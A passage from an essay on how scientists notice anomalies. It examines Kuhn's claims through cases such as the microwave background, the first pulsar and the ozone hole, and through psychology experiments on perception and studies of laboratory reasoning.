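Penzias and Wilson had a more accurate method. They built a switch that connected their amplifier either to the antenna or to a reference source in liquid helium, which boils at 4.2 K. The amplifier's own noise was the same in both positions, so it cancelled out. After correcting for the warmer parts of the reference source, they could check its temperature to within 0.1 K. They found an excess of 3.4 K with a maximum error of 1 K, the sum of the largest possible errors from every source.

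They needed this accuracy because Wilson wanted to measure a faint halo of radio emission around our galaxy. The halo should have contributed less than 0.1 K at their first wavelength, 7.35 cm, so they planned that measurement as a check on the equipment and expected to find nothing.

Penzias and Wilson spent about a year looking for the cause of the excess noise in their antenna. They pointed the antenna at New York City and ruled out man-made noise. They tilted it towards the horizon and confirmed their figure for the atmosphere's contribution, which some astronomers thought should be twice as high. They removed a pair of pigeons, cleaned up the droppings and put aluminium tape over the riveted joints, but the excess fell only slightly. It did not change with the seasons, so it could not come from a source in the solar system. Radiation from particles released by a nuclear test in 1962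 should have faded, but the excess did not.

Penzias and Wilson learned of the explanation by chance, when Penzias mentioned the unexplained noise in their radio antenna to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke. Burke recalled hearing about work by James Peebles, in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Peebles had calculated that radiation from a hot early phase of the universe should still fill space, at a temperature of at least 10 K. The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson left cosmology out of their paper, partly because they thought their measurement might hold up even if the theory proved wrong.

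Other people had had a suitable theory for years without finding the radiation. In 1949 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that its present temperature would be 5 K. In 1964 two Soviet physicists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, calculated what the radiation should look like and consulted Ohm's article, but they misunderstood it and concluded that the temperature was close to zero. A rival theory had drawn attention to Brownian motion, but a relevant theory did not help Doroshkevich and Novikov find the radiation in Ohm's published data.

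The story changed in retellings that made theory seem more necessary to discovery than it was. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, repeats Hacking's example of a 1979 textbook in which radio astronomers point a sensitive receiver at an empty part of the sky to find out whether the theorists were right.

### Telling a new effect from a fault

Without an expected result, it may seem impossible to tell a new phenomenon in the sky from a faulty receiver. The sociologist Harry Collins developed this worry into an argument he called the experimenters' regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains that a correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, but a good apparatus is one that gives correct results. For a new phenomenon, scientists have no agreed result to check the apparatus against. Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's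 claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Collins thought the scientific community settled the dispute by negotiation rather than by evidence.

According to the encyclopedia article, the critics had better reasons than Collins allows, since the groups exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's analyses. The article also lists ways to check an apparatus without a theory of the new phenomenon, such as measuring something already known and eliminating plausible sources of error. Penzias and Wilson did both. The boiling point of helium does not depend on what is in the sky, so they could trust their thermometer before they had any idea what was warming the antenna.

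But a theory of the phenomenon sometimes determines what counts as a problem. Franklin takes an example from the historian Peter Galison. Physicists who studied cosmic rays in the 1930s saw some particles produce showers of other particles and some pass straight through matter. They thought the showers were the puzzle until Robert Oppenheimer and Franklin Carlson calculated that electrons should produce them. The penetrating particles then became the puzzle, and they turned out to be muons, a new kind of particle.

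The other example concerns weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles. One experiment was originally designed to record an event only if it produced a muon, which neutral currents do not produce. The experimenters changed the design only after others had impressed on them the theoretical importance of the search. Closer attention to the output could not have revealed an effect that the apparatus did not record. Kuhn's claim is strongest in such cases, where scientists use theory to decide what their instruments must be able to register.

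### The first pulsar

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was looking for quasars, very distant and powerful radio sources, with a telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed. Compact sources twinkle as their radio waves pass through gas from the sun, so the receiver had to respond to rapid changes. The telescope produced nearly 100 feet of paper chart a day, which Bell examined by eye.

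After some weeks Bell noticed a small patch of what she called "scruff". It didn't look quite like a twinkling source or man-made interference, and she remembered seeing it before from the same part of the sky. She recognised it as odd because she knew what this telescope's charts normally looked like. She later explained that the group had chosen not to analyse the charts by computer at first, because they wanted to become familiar with the instrument and people are good at recognising signals of different character.

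When Bell recorded the source on faster-moving paper, she found pulses about one and a third seconds apart. Hewish at first thought they must be man-made, but the times at which the source appeared followed the movement of the stars rather than the working day, and a second telescope also detected it. Bell soon found another source elsewhere in the sky. In 1968 Thomas Gold argued that such pulses come from rotating neutron stars, which are extremely dense remnants of exploded stars. Astronomers had suggested in the 1930s that neutron stars might exist, but Bell had not been looking for them.

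### The ozone hole

Scientists had a theory of ozone loss before they found the ozone hole. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from industrial gases called CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Models based on their work predicted a gradual loss of a few per cent, mostly at a height of about 40 km, and did not predict a sudden collapse over Antarctica in spring.

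Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey recognised the collapse in ozone from measurements at Halley Bay, an Antarctic station that had recorded ozone since 1957. The October average had long been about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone overhead, but by 1984 it had fallen to about 200. Farman suspected the ageing instrument, but a replacement also gave low readings. The team published its results in May 1985.

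NASA's software marked ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but did not delete them, according to Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data from the agency's ozone-mapping satellite instrument. Their account contradicts a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw away very low readings. In 1984 the team saw that many of the marked readings came from Antarctica in October 1983. They compared them with ground measurements from the South Pole, which showed no such drop but later proved to be wrong. Bhartia had already submitted a conference abstract about the low values when the British paper appeared, and in 1986 the NASA group published maps that showed the size of the hole.

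The software detected the anomaly because it had a precise limit for believable readings. But it marked the readings as possible errors, so they needed a further check, and that check relied on a bad measurement. The British team had a long record from one place and good reason to trust it, so they could more easily tell a real change from a fault.

### Noticing an oddity and knowing what it means

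Research on serendipity, or unplanned discovery, helps to separate these two achievements. In 2018 the science policy researcher Ohid Yaqub proposed classifying such discoveries by whether researchers were looking for something in particular and whether the find solved their current problem, a different problem or one that arose later. Bell and the Bell Laboratories astronomers belong in the same category under this scheme because they were looking for one thing and found another.

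Yaqub also distinguished several ways such discoveries arise. An observation may stand out because of a theory or because of the observer's tools and skills, an error may lead to the discovery, or the people who notice something may depend on a network of contacts to learn what it means. The discovery of the microwave background involved both skilled observers and a network, since Penzias and Wilson found the excess with exceptional equipment but learned its meaning through Burke.

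| Discovery | Expectation that failed | Source of the expectation | Who explained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two electricities | Electrified bodies repel each other | Dufay's earlier trials | Dufay found the rule but not its cause |
| Microwave background | Antenna temperature of 3.3 K | Noise budget | Dicke's group |
| First pulsar | Chart traces show twinkling sources or interference | Weeks of reading one telescope's charts | Gold |
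| Ozone hole | About 300 units in October | Station record since 1957 | Susan Solomon and other atmospheric chemists |

In the three twentieth-century cases, the people who noticed the anomaly did not supply the accepted explanation. Wilson and Bell did not need a theory to see that something was wrong, although Dicke's group and Gold needed one to explain the results. These cases fit well with Kuhn's distinction between discovering *that* something is and *what* it is, but not with his claim that a paradigm must supply the background for recognising an anomaly.

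### What should count as an expectation

A defender of Kuhn can reply that all these people had expectations. Kuhn explicitly counted the assumptions built into laboratory procedures as expectations, and used them to explain why X-rays shocked physicists. A noise budget, a familiar chart and a station record could count too.

The reply is fair, but if any habit or record counts as an expectation, the claim is true almost by definition and so uninformative. It would also give no reason to prefer a community with one theory to a single observer who knows her charts. The claim is much more informative if only a shared theory of the phenomenon counts, but then Dufay's copal and Bell's scruff are counterexamples.

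Franklin's distinction between the theory of the apparatus and the theory of the phenomenon suggests a possible middle position. Penzias and Wilson had no theory of the background radiation, but they calculated their noise budget from accepted theories of antennas, waveguides and the atmosphere. Other radio engineers could follow each step, which is partly why Dicke's group was so quickly convinced. In this case, a version of Kuhn's claim holds if "paradigm" includes the shared theory of the instruments. This defence works less well for Bell, who relied on having seen the patch before, and hardly at all for Dufay, whose apparatus was a glass tube, a piece of gold leaf and a lump of resin.

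The measurements by Ohm and by Penzias and Wilson support Kuhn's claim about precision better than his claim about paradigms. All three worked for the same company, used the same antenna and relied on much the same engineering theory. Both measurements showed an excess of a little over 3 K, but only Penzias and Wilson had small enough errors to know that it was real. The theory was nearly the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the later excess became a discovery.

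## Experiments on how expectation affects perception

Psychologists can show people an anomaly and count how many miss it, whereas historians can study only the anomalies that somebody eventually noticed. Kuhn relied on such an experiment, using doctored playing cards, to argue that discoveries follow a regular sequence. Bird (2012) points out in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* that Kuhn treated such results as evidence. Philosophers of the time were so unused to this kind of evidence that they ignored it.

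### Playing cards in the wrong colours

In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. The students saw the cards in a tachistoscope, which shows a picture for a controlled fraction of a second. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to 1,000, stopping once the student had identified it correctly twice in a row. After every exposure, students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

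No playing card company would print the trick cards, so Bruner and Postman painted them. Their red paint was slightly muddier than the red on printed cards, so they also painted the normal red cards with it to keep the comparison fair.

On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and mismatched cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but even at 1,000 milliseconds they failed to recognise 10.3 per cent of the mismatched ones.

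Bruner and Postman sorted the reactions to mismatched cards into four kinds. In the most common, dominance, the student saw a normal card that matched either the shape or the colour of the real one, so a red six of spades was seen as an ordinary six of spades or an ordinary six of hearts. All but one of the 28 students did this at some point.

In the second kind, compromise, students saw something between the real colour and the one they expected. They described red spades and clubs as purple, brown, olive drab or "lighter than black, blacker than red". The muddy paint can't fully explain these reports, because half the students gave them for mismatched red cards but only 15 per cent did for normal red cards in the same paint.

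Sixteen students also experienced disruption, in which they lost confidence even in what they could normally see at that speed. One of them looked at a red spade for 300 milliseconds, could not make out its suit or colour, and said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Nobody reacted like this to a normal card.

The remaining reaction was correct recognition. It was often sudden, but some students first reported that something was wrong with the card and could not say what. This resembles Kuhn's distinction between recognising *that* something is there and recognising *what* it is. Six students complained that the symbols were the wrong way round. In the top half of a card, hearts point down and spades point up, so a student who took black hearts for spades would correctly see them as upside down. Four of the six later recognised the card.

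Those complaints are the experiment's best evidence for Kuhn's view that precise expectations make anomalies visible. Most people never pay attention to which way the symbols point, and only someone who had absorbed that detail could have used it to discover that "spades" was wrong.

Other students settled on a wrong answer early and kept to it. One called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. In six cases, a student repeated such an error for more than 50 exposures and never recognised the card, although the last exposures lasted a full second. Bruner and Postman thought this habit of fixing on a guess after very little confirmation was perhaps the greatest barrier to recognition.

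### What made recognition easier

Kuhn's comparison with discovery draws attention to how people eventually recognised the trick cards. Bruner and Postman also measured what helped them to do it sooner:

| What the student had already seen | Average exposure needed for a mismatched card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 milliseconds |
| One or more normal cards | 420 milliseconds |
| One mismatched card | 230 milliseconds |
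| Two or three mismatched cards | 84 milliseconds |

Students recognised a mismatched card sooner when they had learned to expect one. After seeing a single mismatched card, they were much faster with the next, and after two or three they needed less than a quarter of the original time. Students who had practised with normal cards were slightly slower than those who had not, although the difference was not statistically significant.

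The effect of the normal cards is a poor test of Kuhn's claim. If a strong sense of the normal makes people quick to see violations, we might expect the normal cards to have helped, but the students already knew playing cards so well that seeing a few more could hardly have made their expectations more exact.

The students also learned something specific from the trick cards. Every trick card broke the same rule, so they could look out for the wrong colour. Bruner and Postman remarked that an incongruity stops being incongruous once people have met it often enough to expect it. By that standard, 84 milliseconds is the time people need for a trick they already know, and scientists who face something new are more like the students who needed 360 or 420 milliseconds.

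Bruner and Postman admitted that their design confounded expectation with practice, since students who had met more trick cards had also spent more time at the tachistoscope. They argued that practice could not be the main cause, because normal cards gave practice too and did not help. However, a normal card gave much less practice than a trick card. A student who recognised a normal card at 30 milliseconds had seen it at most six times, whereas a student who needed 400 milliseconds for a trick card had seen it about 30 times.

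Mismatched cards clearly took longer to recognize, but the reported averages don't establish that they took exactly four times as long. Each student saw at most four mismatched cards, and the first took 360 or 420 milliseconds on average, so the figures in the table can't combine to give a mean below about 190. The overall figure of 114 must come from a different calculation, perhaps a median.

### Resistance or a sensible guess

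Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist recognising the unexpected. They assumed that an observer will ward it off "for as long as possible and by whatever means available". John Horner, a psychologist at Colorado College, and San Tung challenged this reading in a 2011 paper, *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*. FORRT's atlas of replication studies records the outcome of their re-examination as mixed. Its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* quotes their conclusion that the findings "are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The atlas lists no attempt to replicate Horner and Tung's own study, but according to its entry *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, a missing record means only that nobody has indexed a replication.

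People could be slow to recognise trick cards because they are weighing the odds sensibly, rather than because they resist anomalies. Suppose a student thinks that only one card in 1,000 has the wrong colour, and gets a brief glimpse that is 20 times as likely to come from a red spade as from a black one. The odds still favour a black spade by about 50 to 1, so "black spade" is the sensible answer. If the student has just seen a trick card and now thinks that one card in ten has the wrong colour, the same glimpse leaves the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of a red spade. This reasoning predicts both the slow start and the rapid improvement.

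The idea that people weigh evidence against prior belief does not explain the students who gave the same wrong answer more than 50 times. A full second is long enough to see the colour of a card, and by then the evidence should have outweighed almost any prior belief. Those students seem to have stuck to a guess, but they account for only a few cases.

If people were slow to identify the trick cards mainly because they were making sensible guesses from a blurred glimpse, the experiment is weak evidence about the resistance Kuhn attributed to scientists, because Röntgen, for example, could look at his glowing screen for as long as he liked.

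### Objects that people miss while they are busy

People can also miss something in plain view for several seconds. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer followed one team and either counted all its passes or kept separate counts of bounced passes and passes through the air. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the players and stayed visible for five seconds. In half the videos the figures were partly transparent, as in earlier studies, and in the rest they looked solid.

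Simons and Chabris analysed results from 192 viewers, 46 per cent of whom failed to notice the intruder. Even when the figures in the video were solid rather than transparent, a third missed it. Viewers noticed the intruder less often when the task was harder, with 64 per cent noticing it while keeping one count and 45 per cent while keeping two. In an additional test, an intruder in a gorilla suit stopped mid-game, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of the twelve viewers still missed it.

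The counting task caused these failures. Simons and Chabris describe an earlier study by the psychologist Ulric Neisser's group, in which only 6 of 28 people tracking passes saw the woman with the umbrella. Everyone who simply watched the screen saw her. Of the people who had first practised the tracking task twice, 48 per cent noticed her. Practice at the ordinary task had not helped with the playing cards, but it seems to have helped here, presumably because people had more attention to spare.

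That result fits Kuhn's view that settled foundations free scientists to concentrate on details. But these experiments test attention more than expectation, because the participants had made no prediction that the gorilla contradicted, beyond the everyday assumption that a gorilla would not appear in a ball game.

Viewers' focus still affected what they noticed. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of those following the black team noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those following the white team. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours unlike either team's, and which team people followed made little difference to whether they noticed her. An investigator may similarly be more likely to notice an unexpected effect when it resembles the effects she is studying. A framework that directs attention to certain phenomena would then help investigators notice anomalies among them while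 making anomalies elsewhere harder to see.

Warning people to expect something odd can help them notice it, but they may still miss other anomalies. In 2010 Simons made a second video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. As he explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, they watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events. The students who had learned to recognise cards in the wrong colour might likewise have missed a card with an extra symbol.

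People who say they saw nothing may still have registered something. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports new work that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen an object. But a scientist can investigate an anomaly only if she knows she has seen one.

### Experts and gorillas

Psychologists have also tested people whose work depends on careful looking. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Vo and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a nodule, into several scans. Only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, according to Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023). None of the untrained people who did the same task noticed it.

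A large majority of radiologists missed the gorilla, but there is no sign that their training made them more likely than novices to miss it. Robson and Tangen also cite a study in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the original video. A common explanation is that experts find the main task easier and so have attention left over.

Robson and Tangen found a case where training seems to have had the opposite effect. They asked 40 Australian fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. In the sixth and last pair, one print contained a gorilla. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print, and thickened ridges formed its outline.

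| Gorilla | Analysts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small, near the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large, in thickened ridges | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference between analysts and novices was statistically significant for the large gorilla but not for the small one. The analysts were not careless, since they spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair and were right 93 per cent of the time across all six pairs, against 69 per cent for the novices. Ridges look thicker when a finger presses harder, and analysts learn to disregard this because it doesn't help identify whose finger it was. Robson and Tangen therefore think the analysts missed the large gorilla *because* of their expertise.

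That explanation fits the result well, but the evidence is limited. The analysts were on average about twice as old as the novices, and people may miss more unexpected objects as they age. Robson and Tangen reply that a general effect of age or motivation should have appeared with the small gorilla too. The difference between the groups is also no longer significant if they count only the people who mentioned the gorilla while comparing the prints, and not those who described it when questioned afterwards.

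The fingerprint study comes closer to Kuhn's subject than the basketball video, because analysts share training in which variations matter. It suggests how such training can hide an anomaly. When experts have learned to treat a feature as noise, they can miss a pattern in it that a novice sees at once. Priestley similarly passed over a slightly greater shrinkage in his nitrous air test.

The gorilla studies can be criticized because a gorilla has nothing to do with medicine or fingerprints. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, identified five papers on radiology, some of which instead used unexpected findings that mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass. Radiologists who have found one abnormality can also become less likely to notice others, according to the review.

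### A gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students invented figures for the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with men and women in separate files. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Yanai and Lercher asked one group to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. They also asked this group what else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

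Among 33 students, those without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the difference. For example, if 30 per cent of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67 per cent of the others did, a little over twice the rate. With so few students, the real effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

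The study also compared how many students in each group gave up early or never started. Among the 44 students in this comparison, those with hypotheses were more likely to do so, but the difference was not significant. The main comparison has 11 fewer students, apparently because it leaves out those who gave up or never started. If so, the remaining students in the two groups may have differed in motivation or ability as well as in their instructions.

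The hypotheses seem to have changed what students did with the data rather than what they could see in it. Students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that they very often didn't plot it. Many of those who missed the gorilla probably never had it on their screens. Without a plot, their procedure could not show the unexpected result, just as the original design of the neutral-current experiment had no way to record neutral currents.

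The hypotheses were also too vague to test Kuhn's claim about precision. A negative correlation can have any value below zero, and it doesn't determine the shape of the plotted points. A student who expected an oval cloud of points with a correlation of about −0.3 would have had a reason to plot the data and seen at once that the expectation was wrong.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, rejected the study's conclusion. They compared the gorilla in the data to a gorilla-shaped cloud, which is of no scientific interest to a meteorologist. They argued that everybody recognises a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery doesn't stand out in a plot in the same way. They also compared such experiments to stage magic, because the experimenter hides an object, distracts people and then reveals what they missed. Any scene contains indefinitely many things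 that people don't notice, and the experimenter chooses which of them matters.

The comparison with a cloud is unfair in one respect. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* points out that the gorilla invalidates any analysis of correlations in these data. Real step counts and weights would not form a picture of a gorilla, so students who found it learned that the data were invented, while those who missed it were likely to report a meaningless correlation. But the objection about recognition is good. The gorilla violated an expectation that every student already had, so the study can't show how people without specialist knowledge would notice a subtle anomaly in, say, gene expression.

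Yanai and Lercher largely accept this. They wrote in the original article that spotting their gorilla required only some notion of what primates look like, whereas researchers at the limits of scientific knowledge need a deep understanding of their field to see that a pattern is surprising. They also acknowledged that exploring data without a hypothesis produces many spurious patterns that later tests must eliminate. Their experiment counted missed gorillas but not false discoveries, so it didn't measure the drawbacks of working without a hypothesis.

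Felin and colleagues mainly argued that nobody can look at data without a hypothesis. They count hunches, questions and even the choice of a statistical tool as early forms of hypothesis. That may be true in their broad sense, but it does not explain away the result, because the two groups received different instructions and behaved differently. In reply, Yanai and Lercher (2021) defended the more modest claim that it is often useful to analyse a rich data set with an open mind instead of, or in addition to, testing a specific hypothesis. In a second response, *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues insisted that data mean nothing until an observer brings a question to them. Both positions allow scientists to test a precise prediction first and then plot all the data.

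Yanai and Lercher also showed a plot to computer science students and told them what the data supposedly measured. They concluded in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* (Yanai and Lercher 2021) that people with different preconceptions read the same plot differently.

### From single observers to communities

These experiments are good evidence that expectation and concentration can delay or prevent recognition, at least for minutes. But none compared people with precise expectations to people with vague expectations about the same material. The card players all knew the same pack, the basketball viewers differed in their tasks, and the students with hypotheses could predict only the direction of a correlation. Testing Kuhn's claim would require teaching people a regularity with different degrees of exactness, then seeing who noticed when it failed.

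The people in these studies also worked alone, whereas a scientific community needs only one member who notices an anomaly and can convince the rest. Some of Simons and Chabris's figures suggest how much a group might gain. When the figures were transparent and the task was easy, only one in twelve viewers who followed the white team noticed the black gorilla, but eight in twelve who followed the black team did. Suppose that ten people watch independently, with these chances of noticing it:

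| Group of ten viewers | Chance that everyone misses the gorilla |
|---|---|
| All follow the white team | 42% |
| Five follow each team | 0.3% |
| All follow the black team | 0.002% |

A group that shares one focus does best if the focus is right and very badly if it is wrong. If nobody knows in advance whether the gorilla will be black or white, and a white one would reverse the percentages, a group with a single focus misses it about 21 per cent of the time, while the divided group still misses it only 0.3 per cent. This favours some variety in what scientists look for, as Feyerabend wanted, unless their shared framework is a good guide to where anomalies will appear, as Kuhn thought a mature paradigm was.

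The calculation is based on groups of twelve viewers and a gorilla that anyone could identify. It also doesn't account for time. The basketball viewers had one chance, while scientists can repeat an experiment for years, as Rayleigh did with nitrogen. More chances help if the observer takes a fresh look each time, but the student who saw the three of spades 44 times apparently did not.

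## Studies of how scientists handle unexpected results

In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. As he explains in *How scientists think* (1997), he relied mainly on recordings of weekly laboratory meetings, where one researcher presents new results and the others ask questions. Notebooks and later interviews were less useful, because researchers often could not remember how an idea had developed. He interviewed presenters before each meeting to learn what they thought their data meant, and again afterwards. He chose projects that were just starting, before anyone knew which would lead to a discovery, so his recordings include failures as well as successes, unlike Kuhn's historical cases.

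### Blaming the method first

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed twelve of these meetings with Dunbar, four from each of three laboratories. More than half of the results contradicted the researchers' predictions:

| Stage | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Reported at the meetings | 417 |
| Inconsistent with predictions | 223 |
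| – first blamed on the method | 196 |
| – first given a theoretical explanation | 27 |
| Followed up with further experiments | 154 |
| Found again in the follow-up | 84 |
| – then given a theoretical explanation | 51 |
| – still blamed on the method | 33 |

Researchers offered a theoretical explanation for 12 per cent of the inconsistent results when they first appeared, and for 61 per cent of those that recurred. In interviews, they said they were cautious because they knew how often experiments go wrong. The follow-ups suggest this caution was justified, since 70 of the 154 results did not recur. A simple calculation of the odds would also support their preference for artefact explanations.

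The researchers chose which results to follow up, and may have chosen those they already suspected were real, so the figures don't prove that repetition alone changed their minds. Some of the 69 results they did not follow up could also have been genuine discoveries.

Fugelsang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled both the theory and the amount of data. They told 32 participants that a red pill acted on a brain chemical linked to mood, that it acted on bacteria with no link to mood, or that its ingredients were unknown. The participants then saw 40 patients, one at a time, who had taken either the red pill or a blue one and felt happy or neutral. Happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill in the strong data and 30 points more common in the weak data. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness.

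Strong data raised the rating by 2.03 points more than weak data when the theory predicted an effect, by 1.67 when there was no theory, and by 1.27 when the theory predicted no effect. So a theory could make people more or less responsive to the same data, depending on what it led them to expect. After 40 patients, the differences between the theories were no longer statistically significant. The experiment did not vary how precise the theories' predictions were, so it does not test Kuhn's claim about precision.

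### Surprises in an immunology laboratory

In *How Scientists Reason* (1994), Dunbar's student Lisa Baker studied four meetings of the remaining laboratory, a large immunology group. She chose one of the two presenters because he made an important discovery during a meeting, and the other for balance. Of 70 experimental conditions, 22 gave expected results, 27 gave unexpected ones, and the presenter had made no clear prediction for the other 21.

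Dunbar reports 18 unexpected results from what appear to be the same meetings. The difference of nine matches the number of surprises for which Baker could not identify a hypothesis, so Dunbar probably left those out. They are important for Kuhn's claim because in seven of them the presenter had no hypothesis about the condition but still expected a particular result. Six of the seven were control conditions, which researchers include for comparison. The presenters' expectations presumably came from experience with the procedure.

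The group paid far more attention to surprises than to expected results. Baker counted 176 exchanges between the presenter and colleagues about the unexpected results and 23 about the expected ones, or about 6.5 and 1.0 per result. Fourteen of the 27 surprises led to new hypotheses, while none of the expected results did. However, a few surprises took up most of the discussion. People proposed many explanations for results that disproved a long-standing assumption in the field, but none for results that nobody knew enough to interpret.

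Baker also found that the immunologists rarely dismissed surprises. Only 18 of 255 passages of reasoning about them tried to explain the result away, for example as a mistake in the procedure. In the other three laboratories, researchers first blamed the method for 88 per cent of inconsistent results. Part of this difference arises because Fugelsang and colleagues recorded the first explanation for each result, whereas Baker counted every passage. A brief remark about a faulty incubator would barely affect her figures if a long theoretical discussion followed. But counting cannot account for the whole difference, because 18 passages can cover at most 18 of the 27 surprises, or 67 per cent. The immunologists may also have been more willing to believe their results, or the two studies may have distinguished method from theory differently.

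### Controls and colleagues

*Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* (Baker and Dunbar 1996) describes a recorded meeting at a Canadian immunology laboratory that shows how a control creates an expectation. A graduate student, called Ellen in the paper, wants to know whether a certain enzyme plays a part in a disease. She plans to put a DNA probe on hamster tissue and see where it sticks, but she has never got the technique to work. The head of the laboratory insists that she also test cells already known to give a signal. Without them, a blank result could mean either that her hypothesis is wrong or that the technique has failed again.

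Suppose Ellen's hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being right and the technique a 40 per cent chance of working. If she tests only the hamster tissue and it stays blank, the probability of her hypothesis falls only to 37.5 per cent. If the control cells give a signal and the tissue stays blank, the technique has worked and her hypothesis is wrong, at least in this idealised case. If the control cells stay blank too, she knows the procedure is at fault but has learned nothing about the enzyme.

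The expectation about the control cells came from earlier work with them and did not depend on Ellen's theory of the disease. Once the head of the laboratory had explained it, everyone at the meeting could use it to judge her results. He also asked which of her methods was the "industry standard", and urged her to include another probe because "everybody agrees" that its target ought to be there. Laboratories can therefore share exact expectations about a test while they disagree about the theory it is meant to examine. *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery* (Baker and Dunbar, 2000) describes baseline controls and known standards as two such safeguards.

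Researchers do not always act on a surprising result from a control. In Baker's study of the first immunology group, only 4 of the 11 surprises on control conditions led to new hypotheses, compared with 10 of the 16 on other conditions, although the difference was not statistically significant. Baker warns that failing to act on such results can be a mistake, because an odd result on a control may mean that the experiment has failed.

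Colleagues also influence how researchers interpret unexpected results. At an HIV laboratory's meeting, one researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or discarded seven of them. In one immunology group, a researcher had expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to travel only to the heart, and those that cause a joint disease only to the joints. He found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and then what the two types had in common that let them into the heart. During the meeting, the group concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease. Everyone had previously assumed that a single mechanism did both.

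This discovery fits Kuhn's account well, because the result contradicted a specific assumption that the whole group shared. But the researcher had seen that it was odd before he presented it. In Baker's study, 87 of the presenters' 164 passages of reasoning about unexpected results did not follow a question or comment from a colleague. Colleagues contributed more to the explanations, proposing 22 new hypotheses about surprises to the presenters' 19. The recordings therefore give little support to the claim that a community must share an expectation before anyone can *notice* that it has failed, and more support to the idea that colleagues help to work out what the failure means. Even so, the two are hard to separate completely, because presenters had trained in the same field as their colleagues and knew that they would have to answer questions.

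### Scientists analysing their own data

For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded scientists outside such meetings. Two astronomers spent 53 minutes studying images of a ring-shaped galaxy, and a physicist working alone spent 15 minutes examining a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The researchers noted each feature the scientists mentioned and classified it as anomalous or expected. A feature counted as anomalous if a scientist called it odd, questioned it, or compared it to something already classified as anomalous. In unclear cases, the researchers relied on textbooks and interviews.

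The astronomers mentioned 27 features, nine of them anomalous, and the physicist mentioned nine, four of them anomalous. All three scientists returned to the anomalies more often than to the expected features:

| Average number of later references to each feature | Anomalies | Expected features |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, while viewing the same display | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Physicist, while viewing the same display | 5.0 | 1.2 |
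| Astronomers, after changing the display | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Physicist, after changing the display | 7.7 | 5.2 |

The astronomers usually proposed an explanation for an anomaly almost at once, which they seldom did for an expected feature. They then tested most of these explanations against the image and compared the anomaly with neighbouring parts of the galaxy. One anomaly was a region with plenty of gas but no new stars. After rejecting several explanations, one astronomer said they couldn't ignore it, and the other agreed but suggested they "gloss over it". They kept coming back to it and were still discussing it about 20 minutes after first noticing it.

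Some of the anomalies were features that the scientists expected but did not see. The astronomers wondered why there was no hydrogen in the northern part of the ring, and the physicist looked for a peak that his model should have produced. Only someone who expects a peak can notice that it is missing, so these examples support Kuhn better than a strange shape that anyone might spot. The physicist's response also shows how a strong expectation can survive evidence that seems to contradict it. He assumed, apparently correctly, that the scale of the image was hiding the peak, and adjusted the scale until the peak appeared.

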